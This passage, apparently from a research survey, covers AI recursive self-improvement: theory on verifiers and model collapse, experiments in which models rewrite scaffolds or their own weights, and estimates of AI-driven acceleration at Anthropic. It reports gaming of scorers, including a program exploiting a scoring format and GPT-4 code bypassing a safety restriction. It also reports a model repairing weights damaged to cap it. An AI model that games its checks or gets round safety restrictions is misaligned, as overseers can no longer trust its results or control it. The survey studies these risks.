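1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is high if the starting model gives even its most likely answers a low probability. c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its most likely answer to any question, and γ measures how far that answer's probability exceeds that of the second most likely. The proof requires c and γ to stay above zero in every round, and the kind of model used must be able to represent the best solution. As T grows, the term with κ₀ shrinks rapidly, which Fu and colleagues interpret as recovery from a poor start.

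"Failure" here means that the final model gives its own favorite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. The definition ignores whether that answer is correct, so a model that becomes certain that 7 × 8 = 54 counts as a success. Extra rounds can at most halve the bound, because c is the minimum over all versions, including the first, and so √κ₀ can never exceed 1/√c. The theorem explains how a model can become more decisive, but it doesn't establish whether the model will pass a human-level cap or improve without limit.

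### Which verifiers can a loop trust?

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement, from the most reliable to the least.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | People may have stated the wrong goal |
| Execution | Test suite, benchmark | A program can pass the tests and fail elsewhere |
| Learned judge | Reward model, language model as grader | The judge has its own blind spots, which training can exploit |
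| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between its answers | Training may reinforce confident mistakes |

The rules of chess, like proof checkers, are among the strongest signals. In the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, systems improved themselves most where the signal was strongest, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Weaker signals cover far more tasks, since a learned judge can assess almost any piece of writing, while a proof checker can assess very little of it.

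Learned judges can look more reliable than they are. In one well-known comparison, they agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. But if training pushes a model hard toward a judge's approval, the true quality of its work rises and then falls as the model learns to win approval without doing better work. Judging research is especially difficult. Twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and tended to rate them as sounder than human reviewers had. An AI researcher in a closed loop would need this kind of judgment whenever an experiment was too expensive to run.

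The ranking suggests that self-improvement is most likely to raise a capped system's abilities in subjects such as mathematics and programming, which have the strongest verifiers. The system could pass a human-level cap in these subjects and remain weak in others.

### Conditions for unlimited learning

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a closed system would need in order to keep improving. He imagines an observer who judges an agent's performance from outside but cannot pass the verdict in. The agent has to learn from a substitute within the system, such as a reward or a critic. Schaul argues that it can master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

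- **Feedback:** The substitute gives the agent enough information and stays in line with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** The agent keeps producing experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** The system has enough memory and computing power.

His example is a sealed system for mathematics. An agent writes statements and proofs, a proof checker tests the proofs, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on a list. The agent can also invent and store intermediate results, which makes later proofs easier. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem at the time, and stops the system when one appears.

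Schaul notes that in mathematics the proof checker supplies the feedback, which is the hardest part of the problem. In 2024, he thought that no existing method of training language models met the feedback condition for language in general. Predicting the next token doesn't match what users want closely enough. Human ratings do, but they come from outside the system, and a model that imitates them can be exploited. An agent can use feedback to correct its behavior, but it can't use that feedback to fix errors in the feedback itself.

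As a remedy, he proposes that agents play many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable score, while a critic chooses which games are worth playing. The critic would only have to judge whether a game had helped overall, which is easier than judging every answer. But the critic could still drift, or agents could learn to exploit it.

This argument is not a proof, and its feedback condition assumes much of what is in doubt. If feedback stays accurate however able the agent becomes, the main obstacle to self-improvement is already gone. "Any desired ability" also cannot include knowledge of outside facts the system cannot infer. Within a field such as mathematics, though, the argument gives no reason to expect improvement to stop at the human level. If all three conditions hold there, only a shortage of computation or the limits of the subject would stop the loop.

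### Copying without selection

A loop with no verifier has much worse prospects. Suppose a developer trains a successor, R, to imitate the output of an existing model, Q. Zenil and colleagues point out that the average training loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The first term is the unpredictability of Q's output, which training R cannot change. The second term measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when the two are the same, so perfect training would just reproduce Q.

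This proof rules out passing any cap, including human level, but only for a loop that copies everything and trains perfectly on unlimited samples. If a filter discards some answers, the successor has a different target and the proof no longer applies. Zenil and colleagues agree that their result does not cover self-play, proof checking or programs with measurable speed. They write in their subtitle that self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", but they use this term for any process that builds and tests explicit hypotheses or programs. They say the developers of the leading systems of 2026 already build in some of this.

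Training a model to copy a limited sample of its own output makes it worse. Suppose a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and each generation learns how often to give each answer from N samples of the previous generation's output. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random answers differ, then falls by an average of 1/N of its current value per generation. If N is 100, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500. Rare answers are the most likely to be missing from a sample, and once one is missing, no later generation can recover it.

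This loss is a simple form of model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lost the rare cases and then degenerated. This raised the worry that AI-written text on the internet would make later models worse.

In most such studies, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had them write new stories and trained the next generation. The error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept. A model of molecular shapes also held steady when the data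 accumulated, but an image model still got slowly worse.

Linear regression, a simple statistical model, shows why keeping old data helps. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the hundredth has about 100 times the error of the first. If the data accumulate instead, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the total and add error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first generation. The benefit comes partly from keeping the original data and partly from having more data. If each generation trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but made entirely of new synthetic data, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, and reaches about five times its initial level after 100 generations.

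Zenil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different calculation. In their model, each generation mixes a share of outside data with the previous model's output. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the initial difference from the outside data remains after 99 rounds, but if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference remains forever. The difference can therefore disappear even if the outside share shrinks toward zero, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. This result corrects an earlier, stronger claim that the share must stay above some fixed level.

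A model that avoids collapse does not necessarily improve. At best, the model in this calculation matches its outside data, and the regression models never become better than the first generation. Finzi and colleagues argue that a system that learns from human text need not stop at the human level, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer, but a reader trying to predict the name has to infer it from the evidence. In one of their experiments, language models learned to infer hidden information by a method that the program that generated the data never used.

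Retraining a model on its own output can improve it, rather than just copy it, if the output is filtered. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a 2025 analysis of filtered retraining, again uses linear regression and finds that a verifier can make the next model strictly better in the short term. Whether it does depends on the amount of synthetic data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it filters. The theorems on model collapse therefore don't rule out that a loop that keeps its old data and has a good verifier could pass a human-level cap or improve without limit.

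### The limits of what any program can do

The theory of computation sets a different kind of limit. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers an agent that can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that makes the improvements. Let A be all the outside answers the agent can consult, such as a database. Lu proves that if the agent can eventually answer every case of some yes-or-no problem correctly, then a fixed program with access to A could already do so. That program simulates the agent's rewriting step by step, then runs the solver the agent ends up with. So no such agent can decide, for every program that uses A, whether that program will ever stop.

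The theorem lets programs use any amount of time and memory. A program that needs a billion years for each answer still counts as solving the problem, so a capped model and a superhuman successor on ordinary computers face the same boundary. The theorem doesn't prevent the capped model from passing a human-level cap. It rules out unlimited growth only in the sense that a system can't come to solve problems that no program with the same outside help can solve. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps storing answers to a solvable problem, and so can quickly answer an ever wider range of questions without crossing the boundary.

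Lu also studies when a learner can safely stop consulting a teacher, the point at which its loop closes. In one example, the learner must find a rule about three yes-or-no features. It asks three different questions, but the third answer follows from the first two, so two rules still fit all three answers. To be certain of the rule, the learner needs a list, in advance, of questions that would distinguish all the possible rules. Lu proves that no general method can extract such a list from arbitrary programs, although people can often supply one for a particular subject.

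In one set of simulations, Lu had learners stop consulting the teacher from then on once their own answers stopped changing. In 193 of 600 trials, the learner's error rate exceeded the permitted 2 percent. Those learners had settled on answers that were still wrong too often, and without the teacher they had no way to detect the errors.

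## What happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves?

Theory does not settle how far a self-improvement loop with a good verifier can go, but there is now some experimental evidence. Since 2023, researchers have let language models rewrite their own scaffolds, change their own weights and invent their own practice tasks. In all of these experiments, people fixed some parts in advance, usually including the test used to decide which changes to keep. The results therefore show what a system could gain while those parts stayed the same.

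### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

One of the first self-improvement experiments, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), used a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Because the improver is itself code, the researchers had it improve itself, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a separate problem, then used the highest-scoring one to make improvements in the next round.

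In the separate problem, a program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the improver started at about 61 percent, and its average score over five runs rose for up to three rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell. Only 12 percent of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3 percent.

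GPT-3.5 had started ahead, at 65 percent, because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious solutions that often ran out of time. Ranking the two systems by their starting scores would have put the worse self-improver first. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its changes did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver, which then did worse in every later round.

Improvers could also be useful on problems other than the one they were developed on. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that GPT-4 had produced in four rounds and tested it, unchanged, on five new problems. It beat the original improver on all five, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21 to 75 percent on a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on an assignment problem. GPT-4 also proposed search strategies that researchers had published only after its training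 data ended. Even so, Zelikman and colleagues did not think its scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

A larger experiment takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove such things about a real AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on tests instead. Their first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system did the following:

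1. It picked an existing agent, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of a task the agent had failed and proposed one new feature.
3. The agent wrote that feature into its own code.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The archive also kept mediocre agents, because some turned out to be ancestors of good ones. The model, the tasks and the rules for choosing agents stayed fixed.

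The success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The o1 model had access to the hidden tests that an agent had failed, which might have allowed cheating, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the agents' code and found no memorized solutions.

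More than half of the gain on SWE-bench did not depend on recursion. In a comparison run, the first agent did all the rewriting, so the improver never got better, but the success rate still reached 39 percent. That leaves 11 of the 30 points for recursion. The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better at rewriting themselves. It was 51 percent in the full run and 33 percent in the comparison run.

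Recursion more than doubled the cost, from about $10,000 for the comparison run with a fixed improver to about $22,000 for the full run, which took two weeks. The fixed improver's 19 points cost about $530 each, and the 11 extra points from recursion cost about $1,100 each. Part of the gain came from spending more on each answer, since the best agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. Other changes were better tools, such as one that replaces a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it.

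The best SWE-bench agent also worked with models that weren't used to develop it. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the success rate from 19 to 59.5 percent, so a scaffold written by one capped system could make another system much more capable. But the best Polyglot agent, developed with o3-mini, gained little more than one point on Polyglot when run with either of two Claude models.

In July 2026 Weco AI reported a similar experiment with AIDE, its agent for machine-learning research. AIDE writes programs, tests them and refines the promising ones. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes the new system, AIDE², as an outer loop that rewrites this inner agent. According to the technology blog Noqta, the system ran for eight days without human help and produced an agent that beat a scaffold human experts had tuned for two years. The inner agent's tasks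 included machine-learning engineering, algorithm design and scaffold work.

Weco called this the first experimental evidence for recursive self-improvement, but the two earlier experiments also had improvers that improved themselves. The comparison with people is the stronger result, because Zelikman and colleagues had not claimed to match expert scaffolds. That comparison does not by itself show recursion, since a fixed outer loop could produce an excellent inner agent without getting better at producing the next one.

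*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could only partly do this.

### Retraining by AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 went beyond scaffolds and let AI systems change a model's weights.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) automated post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model reasons and responds. Its AI agents entered a public NVIDIA competition in which everyone trains the same 30-billion-weight model to solve logic puzzles. In each round, eight identical agents copied a training setup that people had built and checked. One reran it unchanged to measure random variation, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the research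 plan for the next round. People did not intervene between the first round and the final submission.

The original recipe scored 0.80 on the competition's public leaderboard. Four rounds of work raised this to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and then 0.86, which put the system eighth among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. The campaign took several weeks on clusters of high-end chips, and nobody has repeated it. The final score may slightly overstate the system's performance, because the agents used the same leaderboard to decide what to try next.

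In the third round, the agents raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by training on one type of puzzle where performance was weak. The leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading and told the others to look for changes that might lower its score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached its highest level. Shi and colleagues reasonably regard this as a discovery about how to do the research, but the agents could make it only because the leaderboard gave them outside feedback. Without that feedback, the third round would have looked like the campaign's greatest success.

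The design that worked deliberately prevented most compounding. The improved model never joined the agents that were training it, and only the research plan carried over between rounds, so no round started from the previous round's winner. Shi and colleagues had first tried a more cumulative design, in which specialized agents passed unfinished work to one another as a human team might. They blame its failure on small unmeasured differences that built up with each handover until nobody could tell which changes had helped.

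Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results for comparison. Other agents have done much worse at this kind of work. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports tests in which agents post-trained four small models. On a mathematics competition, the untrained models scored 1.7 percent. The models trained by agents averaged between 0 and 3.3 percent, depending on the agent and its tools, while the versions released by the models' developers averaged 29 percent. The competition was only one of several subjects in the benchmark, but the results suggest that much of A-Evolve-Training's success came from its carefully prepared setup.

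### A model that edits its own weights

In the most literal form of self-improvement so far, a model changes its own weights by writing code. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out which weights to change. In each session it could run itself up to 20 times, to compare an edited version with the original or to examine its internal activity. The framework then tested the chosen edit once on problems set aside for testing, and the model decided whether to submit it.

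The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions, each about three hours long. In the other five, it found nothing worth keeping or withdrew its edit after the final test. The original model answered 57.2 percent of 490 new problems correctly. The submitted edits raised this score by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, though the 0.5-point gain could easily be chance.

The best edit added 0.5 to one type of setting in 48 of the model's layers. It helped mainly because fewer answers ran out of tokens. The original model often found the right answer and then failed to stop. In one case it repeated one sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, it finished only about a fifth of its answers, but 96 percent of those were correct. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the model give answers it could already find, which is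 similar to what sharpening does.

Each of the eight sessions began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the edited model never edited itself. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe the sessions as a series in which the model keeps getting better. The three gains appear in ascending order, but three independent results would do so by chance one time in six.

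The experiment also included smaller models from the same family. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. The 27-billion model measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that failed its tests. These results, together with those for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are some of the best evidence that below a certain level of capability, a system's attempts to improve itself make it worse. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and even the largest model usually failed to find a useful edit.

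In a separate test, Fan and colleagues replaced a small block of weights with strong random noise, which reduced the model's accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The undamaged model, which could examine only the damaged copy, found the faulty part and limited its extreme values, raising the copy's accuracy to 33 percent. The repair used only text problems, yet it also restored 83 percent of the original accuracy on tasks with images. Anyone who tried to cap a model by damaging its weights would have to consider such repairs. However, this damage was unusually easy to find because one weight was nearly 1,400 times the typical size.

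### Self-play that learns or collapses

Language models can train through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. One copy of the model, the proposer, invents problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. Training then improves both. *Absolute Zero* (2025) made this approach well known with a system that needed no human examples of the tasks. The system invented programming problems and ran the code to check that each one worked.

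*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied which part of such a system keeps it stable. The experiments used a model with 4 billion weights and 32 starting tasks. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict what the program would print. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. The researchers could switch this filter off, and they could base the solver's reward either on the program's real output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agreed with one another.

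The model started at 14 percent accuracy. With the filter on, it reached 71 percent when the reward used the real output and 67 percent when the reward used only agreement. It also improved at two related tasks, working out a program's input and writing code. With the filter off, accuracy ended below 1 percent for all four combinations of rewards.

The agreement reward failed because the solver received the full reward whenever all 16 answers were the same, whether or not they were right. Without the filter, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly within about 200 training steps, and almost none were correct. This happened even faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made the solver's answers more likely to agree.

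Rewarding the real output did not help without the filter either, this time because the proposer began to write programs whose output changed between runs, so there was no stable answer to learn. To confirm this, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program has exactly one output. Without a filter, solvers with the real-output reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 53 percent, while those with the agreement reward fell to 38 percent or less. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 60 and 63 percent, a much smaller gain than in Python.

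For these tasks, then, it was enough for a verifier to check the questions and not the answers, which makes the requirement easier to meet. But the filter had to be quite strict. Accuracy on the Python task was still 65 percent when the filter let through 20 percent of the faulty programs, but only 0.4 percent when it let through 40 percent. At that point, the average over several tests was still slightly above its starting level, so anyone who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

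Accuracy can also rise for a long time before it falls. Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps, then let 5 percent of the faulty programs through. Until step 400, accuracy kept up with that of a run whose filter stayed strict, but by step 450 it had dropped to 42 percent, compared with 67 percent in the strict run. A run that let 5 percent through from the beginning did not have this drop, so chance may have contributed.

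Even the healthy runs stopped improving. Progress was fast for about 160 steps, slowed as the system reused old problems, and stagnated after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems were suitable for training. Letting in more of the faulty ones did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding new tasks from outside, which would keep the system improving but make it depend on outside input.

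Training a model on its own output without any selection fails sooner, as the theory of model collapse predicts. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2, a small early model, began repeating itself after long training on its own output. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) found that repeated self-training makes the structure of a model's language poorer.

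### The price of checking

In several of these experiments, producing a possible improvement cost less than testing it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. About 41 of their 80 new agents could still edit code and so went through this test, which cost roughly $14,000 in total. That is almost two thirds of the cost of the run, and it excludes the longer tests they gave the best agents.

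At that share, even if a better model eliminated all other spending, the same budget would cover only 1.5 times as many rounds. To gain more, the system would also have to spend less on testing in each round, for example by finding smaller sets of tasks that predict the full result.

Faster tests made a clear difference to the model that edited its own weights. When each answer could run to about 16,000 tokens, testing was so slow that the model had run itself only seven times when its session ended, and it withdrew its edit. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it ran itself 20 times, 15 of them to test edits, and found one that helped slightly. Shi and colleagues needed another full training run whenever they repeated an experiment to rule out chance, so they used one agent in eight just to measure random variation.

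Less thorough tests are risky because a system that searches for high scores will also find errors in the scoring. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment, a program once scored an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent by returning its predictions in a format the scoring code did not expect. GPT-4 also wrote code that bypassed a safety restriction in 0.42 percent of 10,000 attempted improvements, and an explicit warning did not reduce the rate. The code usually included a comment about efficiency.

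### Ceilings and acceleration

A system cannot pass a limit that its fixed parts impose, so the useful question is how high that limit is. Nobody knows the best result that a given model could achieve with the right scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched the best open, independently checked scaffold designed by people, but fell short of the best commercial ones. AIDE² outperformed its human-tuned rival, which shows that people had not reached the model's limit, but the system had not exceeded that limit either. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced one fixed part, the model, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best agent's success rate was almost ten points higher than it had been after two weeks of self-improvement.

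A fixed test can also limit improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. A-Evolve-Training reached this point with its internal test and needed the leaderboard to continue. Researchers at Cambridge and two companies have proposed a method to get past this limit.

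The runs also differ in whether the improved system did the next round of work. The kind of acceleration that growth models describe can happen only if it does.

| Experiment | Did the improved system do the next round? | Change in score | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-4 | Yes, with the same model | Rose from 61% | Average rose for up to three rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Yes, with the same model | 20% to 50% | Kept improving after the fixed improver had slowed |
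| A-Evolve-Training | No, only the research plan carried over | 0.80 to 0.86 | Gains fell from 0.02 to 0.01 a round |
| Self-Rewriting, best edit | No, each session started afresh | 57.2% to 63.8% | Sessions were independent |
| Filtered self-play, real-output reward | Yes, including its weights | 14% to 71% | Slowed, then stopped |

None of these results demonstrates acceleration. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, because its agents became better at modifying themselves, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report a continuous increase, not an accelerating one. Scores capped at 100 percent may hide some progress, since the last points are often the hardest to gain. But the cap does not explain the slowdown in A-Evolve-Training, where the share of remaining errors removed per round fell from 10–11 percent in the first two rounds to 6–7 percent in the last two.

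These results are weak evidence that acceleration is impossible, because the runs were short, most used models that are now well behind the best, and two of the five never let the improved system take over the work. None of the experiments combined a self-modifying scaffold with a model that retrained itself.

A system can also exceed a cap without accelerating. Suppose a developer had permitted only agents that solve less than 30 percent of SWE-bench. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 20 percent, so it would have qualified. After 80 rounds, its best descendant would have been far over the limit, and so would the best agent from a comparison run in which the improver stayed the same.

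## How far does AI now speed up AI research?

In experiments on AI self-improvement, researchers worked on a small scale and fixed much of the process in advance. At an AI company, getting from one model to its successor involves many people, many models and a great deal of computing power. Four measures could show how much of that work AI now does: the share of code it writes, the time it saves researchers, the quality of its research choices, and how quickly new models become more capable. The share of code is the easiest to measure, but it is the least informative about how quickly capabilities are improving.

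### From code to capability

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives internal figures up to May 2026. By then Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

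The share of code written by AI is even weaker evidence, since it would also rise if engineers had AI do the typing but finished no sooner. The hundredfold increase in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding by AI has a similar weakness, because it measures the agents' compute use rather than their results. That share also can't have started above 1 percent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note a more concrete claim by OpenAI. The company announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

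More code leads to faster progress through several steps, and the gain shrinks at each one. METR (2026) calculated in a July note that if coding used to take up half of a researcher's job, eight times as much code raises total output about 2.8 times (the square root of 8). This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips and labor matter equally, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, 2.8 times as much labor will improve algorithms about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 2.8). Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, capability will improve only about 1.3 times as fast. These shares are rough, and the example leaves out any help that AI gives outside coding.

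Surveys can cover the whole job, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold speedup is very unlikely, and estimates that even this would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. In a study from early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). Reviewing an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticized its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

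Controlled trials now tend to underestimate the speedup. Developers who expect AI to help a lot don't want to work without it, so METR's trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR (2026) therefore treats its measured speedup as a likely lower bound.

Research choices are harder to grade than code, and Claude does best when people have already set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed 97 percent for about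 $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how each session ended compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at these decisions, but the 64 percent doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher, because it covers only moments when the researcher had made a mistake.

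### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast AI capabilities are advancing comes from outside researchers whom Anthropic allowed to study the company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

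For its central measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

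That interval is too narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When the team included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading less plausible. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

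METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If AI supplies 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people now try far more ideas because each no longer takes a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new training method can also change the trend, whether people or AI invent it. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in several capability measures seemed to come from reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models.

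By the arithmetic above, eight times as much code would explain a pace of about 1.3, well short of 1.7. Either AI was helping with much more than code by October, or other causes contributed more than METR guesses. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, says she believes the first explanation. She works backward from a doubling of overall progress. Without more compute, that requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes a four- to ninefold speedup of the researchers. Because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she puts the speedup needed today at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about twelvefold in October, which is close, but they did so by adding emoji to messages in informal polls. Her estimate also depends on the assumption that labor and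 experiments matter equally.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic withheld the analysis behind that finding.

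Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. In its August Risk Report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In a confidential version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

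METR reported that AI mostly helped people do research faster. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Controlled tests can separately measure abilities that jointly affect a company's overall pace. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In each of eight research tasks, such as curating training data or fine-tuning a model, the tested model described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming, so the model's coding skill did not count. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard. If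 that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, though the interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $280 instead of $9,100. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

Measured by the quality of their results after the full 40 hours, models improved at the same rate throughout, doubling about every 14.6 months. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the earlier measure credits a model that beats the expert only for how soon it caught up, not for how much it improved afterwards. A model can therefore do well on that measure by quickly trying the good known options, even if its results then level off. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions,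 and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so this is weak evidence about what models could invent with more time and computing power.

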